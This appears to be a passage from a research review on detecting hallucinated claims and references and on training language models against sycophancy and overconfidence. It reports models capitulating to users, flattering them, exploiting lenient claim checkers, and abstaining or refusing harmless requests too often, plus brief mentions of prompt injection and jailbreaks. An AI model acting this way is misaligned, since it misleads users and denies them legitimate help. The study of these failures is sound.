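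Naboulsi trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model to separate real references from invented ones when the model cites without access to sources. The classifier scored 0.89 on new questions, where 0.5 is chance. A classifier trained on ordinary true and false statements did no better than chance on references. A developer might therefore be able to detect some invented references without checking a catalogue, but a classifier trained on general statements wouldn't be enough.

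### Supported claims that are false

A citation can pass all of these tests and still support a false statement. Menick and colleagues saw this when they tried GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. Their model could find misleading evidence even in authoritative sources, and they warned that "not all claims supported by evidence are true". WebGPT did better than plain GPT-3 on the same benchmark, but a quarter of its answers were still untrue.

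GopherCite's human raters had some protection against this because they were instructed to mark an answer as unsupported if they knew it was false. An entailment check has no such rule, so the answer 1934 would pass with a link to the local-history blog that misprints the date.

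## Experiments with checking claims and training on the results

A checker can run its own search instead of relying on the sources a model cited. That search may find the museum's page as well as the blog that misprints the date. Researchers have measured how well such checkers judge claims and references, and have trained models on the results of the checks.

### Splitting an answer into claims

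Suppose a chatbot writes this partly invented passage: "Workers finished the deck of the Sydney Harbour Bridge in June 1931, and the bridge opened to the public three years later. Its chief engineer, John Bradfield, drew the first sketch of the arch on a ferry ticket. It is Australia's loveliest bridge."

A checker first splits the passage into single claims that make sense on their own, so "three years later" becomes "in 1934". It then searches for evidence on each claim and gives a verdict. A last step revises or removes the claims that failed.

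| Claim | Evidence | Verdict | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers finished the deck in June 1931. | The museum's page gives this date. | Supported | Keep |
| The bridge opened to the public in 1934. | The museum's page gives 19 March 1932. | Refuted | Change to 1932 |
| John Bradfield was the chief engineer. | An encyclopedia entry confirms it. | Supported | Keep |
| Bradfield drew the first sketch on a ferry ticket. | The search finds nothing about a ticket. | Not enough information | Remove |
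| It is Australia's loveliest bridge. | None applies. | Opinion | Keep or remove |

A checker's verdicts depend heavily on the rules it is given. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) instructs its checker to answer "supported" only if the evidence establishes the whole claim, and not to treat missing evidence as a refutation. The checker must also report conflicts between sources instead of letting copied passages outweigh the rest, so ten websites that copied the misprinted 1934 would not override the museum.

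The procedure grew out of three systems from 2023 and 2024. FActScore split a text into single facts and computed the share that a reliable source supported, which is two out of five, or 40%, for the bridge passage. SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, had a language model split the text and search the web for each fact. These two systems only score an answer, while Chain-of-Verification also has the model test and correct its own draft. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes several successors, including VeriScore, which leaves out opinions and other claims that nobody can check. This would raise the bridge passage's score to 50%.

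### What checkers let through

The most harmful mistake a checker can make is to pass a claim that has no support. In *EAVer* (2026), Zheng, Zheng and colleagues measured how often this happens. They compared their own checker with the older systems, which they reran, and with language models that judged claims without searching. The table gives the share of unsupported claims that each passed as supported on two benchmarks. People labelled the claims in FaStFact-Bench.

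| Checker | Searches per answer | VeriFastScore data | FaStFact-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, no search | 0 | 89.2% | 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no search | 0 | 68.8% | 42.1% |
| FActScore | 35.9 | 56.6% | 47.4% |
| SAFE | 106.9 | 64.0% | 65.6% |
| VeriFastScore | 15.6 | 38.3% | 36.3% |
| EAVer (Qwen3 8B) | 3.1 | 41.6% | 35.9% |

Even the best of these systems passed more than a third of the unsupported claims. EAVer's main advantage is efficiency, because it groups claims about the same subject, searches only for groups in which its confidence is not high, and writes a short note on the results that it can reuse for related claims. It also had the best combined score on both benchmarks when wrongly rejected claims were also counted. The comparison is limited because it scored only claims whose wording resembled one on the benchmark's list. FActScore's claims matched the FaStFact-Bench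 list poorly, so its 47.4% is based on fewer cases.

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) studied when checkers fail. They split eleven older models' answers to 85 questions into 1,913 claims. The questions were about misleading information from Japanese social media, such as whether calling an ambulance in Japan is free. Three professional annotators compared each claim with pages from approved sources. Of the claims they could settle, 21% were false.

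Six models then checked the claims. When they received the exact passage that settled a claim, they scored between 0.69 and 0.77, where 1 is perfect. When they had to find that passage among up to ten pages, the two commercial models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, still scored about 0.70, but the weakest open model fell to 0.46. All six were less accurate on claims that directly answered the question than on supplementary ones. Sonnet 5, for example, judged 77.0% of the supplementary claims correctly and 67.0% of the direct answers. An average over all claims hides this difference because supplementary claims outnumber direct answers by about five to two. It can also make a bad answer look good. An answer with a wrong statement about the ambulance fee and nine true supplementary claims would score 90%.

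Extra context can also make a checker more lenient. When Niwa and colleagues added the original question and the full answer to the prompt, all four open models became much more likely to approve claims. LLM-jp-4 labelled 54% of claims as supported when it saw the claim, the date and the deciding passage, but 93% when it also saw the question and full answer, even though it was instructed to judge only the claim. The commercial models changed far less. This is direct evidence for keeping the conversation away from weaker verifiers, since the open models were swayed even when no user was pressing for the answer.

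### Checking references

A checker can look up a reference in a catalogue, which seems easier than checking a claim, but it has to distinguish invented references from real ones that have no exact match. Catalogues are incomplete, and authors abbreviate names, cite preprints and get years wrong.

*CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduces two test sets. The first contains 3,586 real references and 2,500 fake ones made by altering titles, authors, venues, years or identifiers. The second contains references from actual manuscripts, 2,889 correct and 467 with errors or invented parts. The paper's own checker reads the reference, looks it up among those it has already verified, searches the web and then consults scholarly databases. It accepts a reference only if all the details agree, with some tolerance for name formats and for preprints that later appeared elsewhere. The table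 gives the share of fake references that each checker caught and the share of real ones it wrongly flagged.

| Checker | Generated set: caught | Generated set: wrongly flagged | Real manuscripts: caught | Real manuscripts: wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 91.4% | 0% | 78.4% | 47.7% |
| GPTZero | 72.4% | 17.4% | 72.4% | 47.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0% | 93.8% | 74.7% | 26.2% |
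| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.2% | 14.2% | 75.2% | 14.3% |
| CiteAudit | 97.1% | 3.8% | 95.1% | 5.2% |

Shi and colleagues argue that the generated set is a faithful substitute for real errors because GPTZero, a commercial detection service, caught the same share of fakes there as in the manuscripts. That comparison leaves out the real references. GPT-5.2 flagged none of them in the generated set but almost half in the manuscripts, so a developer who tested it only on clean, generated data would have expected no false alarms. CiteAudit did much better, but the makers of the benchmark also wrote its rules.

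### Why most alerts can be false

A false-alarm rate of 5% sounds harmless. Suppose that a conference checks 1,000 references, of which 2%, or 20, are invented. A checker that detects 95% of them raises 19 correct alerts. It also flags 5% of the 980 real references, which makes 49 false alerts. Only 19 of the 68 alerts, or 28%, are right. In general,

share of alerts that are right = d × b / (d × b + f × (1 − b)),

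where d is the detection rate, f the false-alarm rate and b the share of references that are invented.

The same checker's alerts are far more reliable on a reference list that a chatbot wrote from memory. If half of 1,000 such references are invented, it correctly flags 475 and wrongly flags 25, so 95% of its alerts are right. False alerts also do less harm there, because the chatbot only drops a real reference, whereas a conference that acts on a false alert accuses an honest author of fabrication.

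In *HALLMARK* (2026), Kim, Brendel and Reizinger compared checkers on 2,526 references to see which would be usable at a conference. The real references came from a computer science database. The rest each had one of 14 kinds of fault, such as a made-up identifier or swapped authors on a real paper. The last column below applies the formula assuming that 2% of references are faulty, a rough estimate of the true rate.

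| Checker | Faulty references caught | Real references flagged | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier lookup only | 21.8% | 4.3% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 16.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | 16.1% | 10.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 96.7% | 47.8% | 4.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% | 2.6% |
| bibtex-updater | 82.0% | 5.1% | 24.8% |
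| bibtex-updater, then Sonnet 4.6 | 99.0% | 3.7% | 35.3% |

Access to databases helped GPT-5.1 catch more faults but didn't reduce its false alarms. The model tended to flag a reference if any one database had no match, and every database lacks some real papers. Kim and colleagues tested this rule on its own by searching three databases for each title. Flagging a reference if any database lacked the title produced false alarms on 72.9% of real references. Flagging it only if all three lacked the title cut this to 4.9% but caught only 25.1% of faulty references, because a reference with a real title but the wrong authors still has a match.

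Their program bibtex-updater therefore also looks for contradictions between the reference and the record. It passes the references it can't settle, about a fifth of the total, to a language model. The results are the best in the table, but Kim and colleagues developed the program alongside the benchmark and treat its scores as an upper limit.

Language models that check references from memory do poorly on recent papers. GPT-5.1 flagged 75.9% of real papers from 2024 and 2025, many of which appeared after its training data ended. Errors are also harder to detect in references written by more capable models. In a separate set of references produced by ChatGPT, Sonnet 4.6 caught 94% of the faulty ones from GPT-3.5 but 58% of those from GPT-4, because GPT-4 more often got the details of a real work wrong. Kim and colleagues point out that there is no agreement on whether a real paper cited with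 the wrong venue counts as a hallucination, and that the ranking of checkers depends on which definition is used. They recommend that a person review every alert.

### When a model can check itself

Without any outside source, a model can answer a question several times and compare the results. Kalai and colleagues' two-answer safeguard is a simple version of this. The method relies on guesses varying more than learned answers do, so it can expose guessing but makes a well-learned mistake look correct. If a model picks at random among ten years, five answers will all agree only 0.01% of the time (10 × 0.1⁵). If it has learned the wrong year and gives it 98% of the time, five answers will agree on that year about 90% of the time (0.98⁵).

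In *Do I Really Know?*, Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemma 2 9B abstain from answering trivia questions when its repeated answers disagreed. Its wrong answers fell from 22.0% to 11.3% of questions, while its right answers fell only from 77.0% to 74.0%. About half of the wrong answers were therefore consistent enough to pass the check. A user's mistake can pass too, because if a statement like "I believe it opened in 1934" stays in the prompt, the model may adopt it in every answer.

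Joseph (2025), in *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, describes the steps of Chain-of-Verification. The model drafts an answer, writes questions that test the facts in it, answers each question independently and then revises the draft. Answering independently keeps the model from repeating its draft. But the answers still come from the same memory as the draft, so the model may confirm an error.

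Language models check claims poorly from memory. In Niwa and colleagues' study, no model scored above 0.60 without evidence, but every model scored at least 0.69 when given the deciding passage. Zheng and colleagues found that Qwen3 8B without search accepted almost nine in ten unsupported claims. Neither experiment had models revise their own answers, so they measure only the judgment that self-correction depends on.

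If a developer automates a message like "Are you sure?" to make a model check and revise its answers, the message may trigger the capitulation that Yao and colleagues measured, and the model would then abandon right answers as well as wrong ones. A specific question that doesn't hint at an error puts less pressure on the model.

### Teaching a model to probe its own answer

Altinisik and colleagues built self-checking into training with a method called VeriFY. Suppose a model is asked when the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened and first answers 1929. A larger model writes a probing question, such as "Was the bridge already open in 1930?" The model being trained replies, without seeing its first answer, that workers were still building the arch. It then answers the original question again with that exchange in view and says 1932. A judging model finds that 1929 and 1932 conflict, so the training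 example ends with "I don't know". If the two answers had agreed, it would have ended with that answer.

The researchers produced such examples from the 87,622 training questions of TriviaQA, a trivia dataset, and fine-tuned each model on its own examples. Many examples contain a wrong answer, which ordinary fine-tuning would teach the model to repeat. VeriFY keeps the wrong answer in the text the model reads but excludes it from the text the model learns to write, so the model learns to respond to a doubtful answer without learning the answer.

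The table compares VeriFY with two alternatives by the percentage of trivia questions each model answered correctly and incorrectly. Refusal training teaches a model to abstain on questions it previously got wrong.

| Model | Original | Refusal training | Repeated answers | VeriFY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 77.0 / 22.0 | 64.3 / 6.9 | 74.0 / 11.3 | 74.7 / 10.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.9 / 14.8 | 70.2 / 9.5 | 58.4 / 2.1 | 75.8 / 9.7 |
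| Qwen 2.5 3B | 55.5 / 40.5 | 33.5 / 5.7 | 14.8 / 1.7 | 52.2 / 19.1 |

VeriFY kept more right answers than either alternative in all three models, but it never had the fewest wrong ones. For Gemma it did only slightly better than comparing repeated answers, though it needs no repeated sampling after training. Comparing repeated answers worked badly for Qwen because the small model often misjudged whether its own answers agreed.

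Altinisik and colleagues put the overall reduction in hallucination at 9.7 to 53.3% and the loss of recall at 0.4 to 5.7%. They define recall as

right answers / (right answers + unnecessary abstentions),

where an abstention is unnecessary if the original model had answered that question correctly. By this measure some models lost more on the trivia questions. Gemma 2 9B kept a recall of 94.3%, but Qwen 2.5 3B kept only 90.0%. Harder questions left many errors in place. On HotpotQA, where an answer combines several facts, the share of Gemma 2 9B's answers that were right rose from 44.2% to 56.0%.

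The researchers' choice of training examples explains part of the remaining error. They kept an example only if the first answer was right and the second agreed with it, or if the first was wrong and the second conflicted with it. They discarded cases where a model repeated its mistake, because the consistency check would have taught the wrong lesson. As a result, the final model was never trained on the errors that self-checking is worst at finding.

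Training a model to abstain also failed when the examples came from a different kind of model. Gemma 2 9B, trained on examples from Qwen 2.5 7B, abstained on only 1.5% of questions. The examples reflected Qwen's uncertainty, which is a poor guide to the gaps in Gemma's knowledge.

### Separate rewards for abstaining

Reinforcement learning can teach abstention without written examples of self-checking. In *TruthRL* (2025), Wei, Yang and colleagues gave a model +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Their training method samples a group of responses to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average:

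advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Suppose a group has two responses, a wrong answer and an abstention. If only right answers are rewarded, both get −1, so neither has an advantage and the model learns nothing from the pair. If the wrong answer gets −1 and the abstention gets 0, the mean is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the abstention has an advantage of +1 and the wrong answer has −1.

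On CRAG, a set of factual questions, Llama 3.1 8B with retrieved documents answered 48.8% correctly and 43.5% wrongly before this training. Training that rewarded only right answers produced 60.3% right and 39.5% wrong, with almost no abstentions. Training with three separate rewards produced 56.6% right and 19.4% wrong, so accuracy was less than 4 points lower than with the first method and there were about half as many errors.

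Changing the reward for abstaining changes how confident a model must be before an answer pays. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention a, a model with confidence p should answer when 2p − 1 exceeds a, which means when p exceeds (1 + a)/2. Wei and colleagues trained the model with three values of a:

| Reward for abstaining | Confidence needed | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
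| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The model abstained more as the reward rose, in line with the formula. Models often ignore a penalty stated only in a prompt, so including it in training is an advantage. However, each of these models learned one fixed trade-off, so it can't guess more in a quiz and abstain more on medical questions.

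One of the tests comes close to measuring deference to the prompt. Some CRAG questions name the possible answers, such as "Which is larger, A or B?", and naming an option makes a model more likely to choose it. On these questions, the three-way reward raised correct answers from 49.5% to 68.9% and lowered wrong ones from 39.8% to 16.5%. But the questions don't favour either option, so the result doesn't show whether the model would resist a user who favours one.

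### Models that abstain too much

Training can produce a model that avoids hallucination by abstaining on every question. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) trained the small model Granite 3.3 2B on multiple-choice medical questions. The model never abstained when the reward for abstaining was −0.5, and always abstained when it was 0.3. Qwen3 4B was less sensitive to the reward. At 0.3, it abstained on 41.0% of questions, and its wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3%. The same training failed on open-ended questions because the models said "I don't know" so rarely that there were almost no abstentions to reinforce.

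*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gave correct answers and abstentions the same reward of 1, so a model should in theory always abstain. Qwen3 8B still answered many questions because training also kept it close to its original behaviour, but it abstained on 55.2% of PopQA, a set of questions about famous and obscure entities. Its accuracy fell by less than 15% in relative terms.

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) explain in *KARL* how a model can learn to abstain more and more, even when abstaining earns a reward of only 0. Early in training, many groups of responses contain wrong answers and abstentions but no right answer. Abstentions score above average in these groups, so the model abstains more and samples fewer answers, which gives it fewer chances to find a right one. If it ends up abstaining on everything, all responses earn the same reward and learning stops. With fixed rewards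 of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, Llama 3.1 8B abstained on 53.6% of Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and Qwen 2.5 7B on 83.0%. Qwen's right answers fell from 23.0% to 11.9%.

Their method bases the reward on the model's current ability. An abstention earns −1 if at least one response in the group is right and +1 if none is. A first stage of training mixes in questions that reward only right answers, so that the model looks for answers before it learns to decline. Compared with the fixed rewards, this method raised Llama's right answers on Natural Questions from 34.9% to 42.7% and its wrong answers from 11.5% to 16.7%.

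*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) applies a similar idea to search agents. A right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and an abstention earns 1 − p, where p is the agent's estimated chance of answering that question correctly. If p is 0.7, answering earns 0.7 on average and abstaining earns 0.3. If p is 0.2, answering earns 0.2 on average and abstaining earns 0.8. A further adjustment lowers or raises the reward if the agent abstains too much or too little overall.

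The results of Wei and colleagues only partly support their conclusion that the fixed three-way reward does not make models too cautious. After training, their Llama model with retrieved documents answered more questions correctly on all four benchmarks. Without documents, Qwen 2.5 7B abstained on 91% of the questions in MuSiQue, the hardest benchmark, and its correct answers there fell from 7.9% to 3.6%. Models seem more likely to abstain too often if they rarely answered correctly before training, which is another reason to combine such rewards with retrieval.

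### Rewarding honest confidence

A model could also give its answer along with a probability, and leave the decision to the reader. To train this, a developer needs a reward that is highest when the stated probability is honest. One standard choice is a squared penalty. If the model states confidence c, the penalty is (1 − c)² when the answer is right and c² when it is wrong. For an answer with a true chance p of being right, the expected penalty is

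p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c²,

which is smallest at c = p. A model that is right 60% of the time loses 0.24 on average if it says 60%, and 0.40 if it claims to be certain.

With this penalty alone, a model could give an absurd answer, state a confidence of 0% and lose nothing. Adding 1 point for a right answer fixes this. If a model honestly states a confidence of p, its expected score is then p − p(1 − p), or p², so answers more likely to be right have higher expected scores. Wei and colleagues cite two projects from 2026 that train models to express their confidence, *Beyond Binary Rewards* and *Rewarding Doubt*. Stated confidence would let one model serve both a quiz player and a doctor, each with a different threshold. But it can't reveal a firmly learned mistake unless training includes enough questions on which the model was confident but wrong.

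### Learning to please the checker

All these rewards depend on the method used to judge whether an answer is right. That method is fairly reliable for short questions with stored answers. Wei and colleagues had three different models judge the trained Llama model's answers to CRAG, and the judges marked 18.2%, 19.4% and 20.2% of them wrong. So the improvement doesn't depend on the quirks of one judge, although all three compared answers with the same stored answer and could still make the same mistakes.

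Long answers have no stored answer to compare with, so a claim checker has to supply the reward, and training then reinforces the checker's mistakes. Suppose each claim earns +1 if the checker passes it and −1 if it doesn't. SAFE passed 64% of unsupported claims in Zheng and colleagues' test. At that rate, an unsupported claim would earn an average of 0.64 − 0.36 = +0.28, so the model would gain by adding more of them. VeriFastScore passed 38.3% on the same data, which would make the average about −0.23. Training would then discourage unsupported claims in general, but would still reward the kinds that this checker tends to miss.

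## Training experiments against sycophancy

Training a model on rewards from users reinforces whatever pleases them. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. Researchers have since tested several ways to train models not to behave like this. Each method raises two questions: does it work against kinds of pressure that the training left out, and does the model still accept correction when the user is right?

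### The update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI finished releasing the GPT‑4o update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, so the company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company focused too much on short-term feedback. Its second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), identifies a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

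The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but in an early assessment OpenAI said it believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company did not publish an experiment that removed only the reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so outsiders can't tell how much that reward contributed to the sycophancy.

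Automated tests before release generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. But the user trial's measures included thumbs ratings, so the trial was likely to miss the same problem as the reward. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and launched the update based on the user data.

Afterwards, the company added sycophancy tests to its release process and gave testers' judgments more weight. It also promised to let behavioural problems, including hallucination, block a launch, and to base rewards more on long-term satisfaction. Most of these changes help catch a sycophantic model before release, but preventing one requires changes to training.

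### Examples in which the user's opinion is uninformative

In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023), Jerry Wei and colleagues fine-tuned models on artificial examples in which the user's opinion is unrelated to whether a claim is true. For instance, one user might agree that the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1932 and another might disagree, and the model should confirm the date to both. Some users are right, so a model can't succeed by contradicting everyone.

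The method needs questions with known answers. Later researchers disagree about how well it transfers. Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, write that it generalises poorly to other forms of pressure. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, reprint a proposal in which a researcher credits it with reducing sycophancy beyond the training templates. Neither paper tests the original method directly.

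### Practising against pushback

*Sycophancy under Pressure* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2025) introduces Pressure-Tune, a method that trains models on simulated arguments. Each of the 11,190 dialogues starts with a science question and a correct answer. The user then objects and names a wrong option. A stronger model that has been told the correct answer writes a reply explaining why the user's option is wrong and the original answer is right. Supervised fine-tuning on these dialogues teaches the smaller models to produce such replies.

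The table gives percentages before and after training. A model resists an objection if it first answers correctly and then does not switch to the user's wrong option. It resists a hint if it rejects a wrong option that the user suggests in the first message.

| Model | Resisted objections | Resisted hints | Accuracy without pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 31.9 → 87.5 | 70.9 → 73.8 | 81.2 → 82.3 |
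| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.7 → 58.3 | 58.1 → 73.7 | 89.8 → 89.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.9 → 68.2 | 26.3 → 33.3 | 79.3 → 80.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.9 → 88.0 | 7.2 → 63.4 | 80.3 → 76.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | 54.9 → 99.0 | 74.2 → 78.3 | 85.2 → 85.2 |

Every training dialogue contained an objection to an earlier answer, so hints in the first message were a new kind of pressure, and most models improved much less at resisting them. Llama 3 8B went from giving up nearly all its correct answers when challenged to giving up about a third, but it still followed most hints. This fits the finding by Yao and colleagues that prompt deference and capitulation arise at different stages of training. Llama 3.1 8B improved on both, but its accuracy fell by 3.5 points.

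The bigger weakness is that the user is wrong in every training dialogue. Zhang and colleagues say that their models still respond to valid feedback, but they report no test in which the user is right, so a model that rejected every objection would get a perfect score.

In one experiment, when Qwen3 4B's first answer was wrong, the user suggested a different wrong answer. The model adopted the suggestion 90% of the time before training against sycophancy and 23% of the time afterwards. It was right to resist, but it may have learned to defend any first answer rather than to recognize wrong suggestions. A test with correct suggestions would distinguish these explanations.

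### The same answer with and without a hint

Consistency training doesn't need anyone to know the right answer. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, first asked a model a neutral question and saved its response. They then added a user's preference for a wrong option to the question and trained the model to give the saved response anyway. If x is the question with the hint and y the saved response, training minimises

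loss = −log p(y | x).

A second version trains the model's internal activity. As the model reads the text that the two prompts share, training reduces the squared difference between its activity with the hint and its original activity without it. A preliminary experiment on Gemma 2 2B had suggested that this could work: copying the activity from the neutral prompt into a run with the hint raised the share of cases where the model avoided the user's wrong option from 49% to 86%.

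The next table shows that share for models before training and after three kinds of training. The last column is for DPO, with the neutral response as preferred and the response to the hint as rejected.

| Model | Before | Same response | Same activity | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% | 72.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% | 71.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% | 66.1% |
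| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% | 72.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% | 73.0% |

Both versions of consistency training helped every model, though Gemini 2.5 Flash had less room to improve. DPO worked best for the smallest model but made Gemini more sycophantic. When Irpan and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini on old GPT-3.5 Turbo responses instead of its own, the model's accuracy on neutral questions fell from 90.3% to 66.4%.

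The test questions came from a different collection than the training questions, but in both sets the user suggested a wrong option. The experiment therefore provides evidence about whether a model defers to a suggestion in the prompt, but not about whether it abandons its answer after a user objects.

Consistency training teaches a model to disregard the user's opinion whether it is right or wrong. Suppose the bridge opened in 1932, but the model invents 1929 when nobody suggests a date. The training would teach it to keep saying 1929 to a user who wrongly believes 1934, which replaces a sycophantic error with a hallucination. It would also teach the model to say 1929 to a user who correctly says 1932.

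Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on the model behaving well on the neutral prompt, and that a model might learn to ignore too much. Gemini overcorrected when they used the method against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety rules. The share it answered of one set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones fell from 98.1% to 73.1%, although milder settings reduced it less. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) cites later work in which consistency training worsened misbehaviour that a model already had.

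### A reward with five parts

Mohsin and colleagues designed a reward to teach a model to ignore a user's status but not the evidence in front of it. They built 800 groups of prompts, each with one question and two passages of evidence that support opposite answers. In one group, the question is whether governments should introduce a universal basic income. One passage describes a Finnish trial with good results, and the other gives estimates of high costs and reduced work. The user favours the policy in every prompt, but speaks as a student in some and as an economist or a Nobel laureate in others.

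For each passage, the researchers saved the model's answer without any pressure, b. A classifier then compared b with the new response, y, and estimated the probability that b implies or contradicts it. The reward combines five terms:

| Term | Calculation | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure resistance | 1 − P(b contradicts y) | Always |
| Context fidelity | P(b implies y) | Always |
| Position consistency | P(b implies y) − P(b contradicts y) | When the evidence opposes the user |
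| Factual correctness | P(b implies y) | Mathematics and physics |
| Generic agreement, subtracted | 1 if y hedges, plus P(the user's opinion implies y) | Always |

The total is a weighted sum. A vague answer that contradicts nothing would pass on pressure resistance alone, so position consistency requires the model to take the side that the evidence supports. The last term discourages both hedging and agreement. Unlike the penalty that Shapira and colleagues derived, it also applies when the user is right, though the other terms then reward agreement.

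Training has two phases. In the first, supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to reproduce the answers it gave without pressure. In the second, the model writes four responses to each prompt, and reinforcement learning makes those that score above the group's average more likely. An early version of the second phase failed because the model drifted towards short, evasive replies that all earned similar rewards. The researchers fixed this by giving no reward to responses under 60 words.

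Training only on the first phase's good examples, which included no pressure, made Llama 3.1 8B more sycophantic. On opinion questions with the Nobel laureate, the share of responses that kept the model's original position fell from 88.7% to 74.1% after the first phase, then rose to 95.2% after the second. The paper's text describes the first phase as a modest improvement, but its tables show this drop. The first phase still helped, since skipping it made the final model worse on all four main measures.

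Mohsin and colleagues also removed one term at a time:

| Term removed | Measure most affected | With all terms | Without this term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure resistance | Change in the answer under pressure | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Context fidelity | Match with the answer given without pressure | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Position consistency | Difference between answers to opposite evidence | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| Generic agreement | Hedging and agreement with the user | 0.00 | 0.29 |
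| Factual correctness | Match with the answer given without pressure | 0.18 | 0.15 |

Removing a term mainly affected its matching measure, so the first four terms seem to control different behaviours. Factual correctness has the same formula as context fidelity and affects the same measure, which suggests it mostly adds weight to that term. But the same classifier supplies both the rewards and the measures, so only outside tests can show whether sycophancy in general fell.

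In one such test, from earlier work by Sharma and colleagues, the user suggested a wrong answer in the question. After training, five models followed the suggestion 15 to 17 percentage points less often. Llama 3.1 8B's rate fell from 71.5% to 55.0%, so it still followed most of these suggestions. When the user asked "Are you sure?" after an answer, the models gave in only 0 to 4 points less often.

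The follow-up test behind the second result was probably too gentle to measure capitulation, so the result doesn't mean that the training failed. The models gave way at most 6.2% of the time before training, which left little room for improvement. Llama 3.1 8B never gave way in this test, yet Zhang and colleagues found that it abandoned 92% of its correct answers when the user named a wrong alternative.

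The benefit also varied across other kinds of pressure. On opinion questions, training helped when the user cited an expert or a majority, but not when the user was emotionally invested in a view. On ELEPHANT, the personal-advice benchmark, the researchers report that training reduced emotional validation and indirectness but did not improve how the model challenged the user's assumptions.

This experiment tests for stubbornness better than the others because the evidence supports the user in half the prompts. On factual questions where the user was right, Llama 3.1 8B kept the position it took without pressure in 98.4% of cases after training, compared with 97.9% before, so it had not learned to contradict users automatically. But the supporting evidence was already in the prompt, so the test doesn't show whether the model would accept a valid correction to something it remembered wrongly.

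### Remedies devised by AI agents

Chen and colleagues, in a study from Anthropic, had AI agents search for remedies. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on each of ten failures for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tested them on a small open model and shared their results. Each method was limited to about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor and could not use answers written by a stronger model.

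For sycophancy, the agents worked on Qwen3.5 2B with three tests: factual questions in which the user gives an opinion, feedback on users' work, and personal advice. The score on each was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved,

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score),

and the overall score was the geometric mean of the three. A method that failed to improve any one test therefore scored zero overall.

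The best method scored 26.4% overall. It first made a less sycophantic "teacher" by shifting the internal activity of a copy of the model away from a sycophancy direction, then trained the original model to match the teacher's probabilities. The improvement was 67.7% on feedback and 33.3% on personal advice, which, given the overall score, implies less than 10% on factual questions. The method was therefore much better at reducing flattery than at stopping the model from adopting a user's false claim.

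For all ten failures, the best methods also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen, which for sycophancy used false assumptions and repeated pushback. Success on the agents' own tests did not always transfer. When the researchers required more original ideas, the agents found a sycophancy method that scored higher on the three tests but did barely better than the untrained model in simulated conversations. In a separate run on prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in a document, the agents had to improve the score on only one test. The winning method scored 70.9% on that test but −11.9% and 2.0% on two others.

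Two larger experiments, on models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, targeted ten failures together, including sycophancy, misinformation and concealed uncertainty. All ten improved in both models, so reducing sycophancy didn't require more misinformation or false confidence. However, the models became less helpful. In the smaller model, the best acceptable method achieved 16.7% of the possible improvement on sycophancy. Another method achieved 64.5%, but the researchers rejected it because it made the model refuse too many harmless requests.

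That check detects needless refusals but not stubbornness towards users who are right. The agents' remedy for deception suggests a way to train against stubbornness. The remedy's training examples included pairs of prompts that differed only in whether a planted statement was true, and the model had to correct the false statement and accept the true one. This applies the principle behind the 2023 synthetic data to more varied prompts. Pressure-Tune could add dialogues in which the model's first answer is wrong and the user corrects it.

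### Changing the examples or changing the reward

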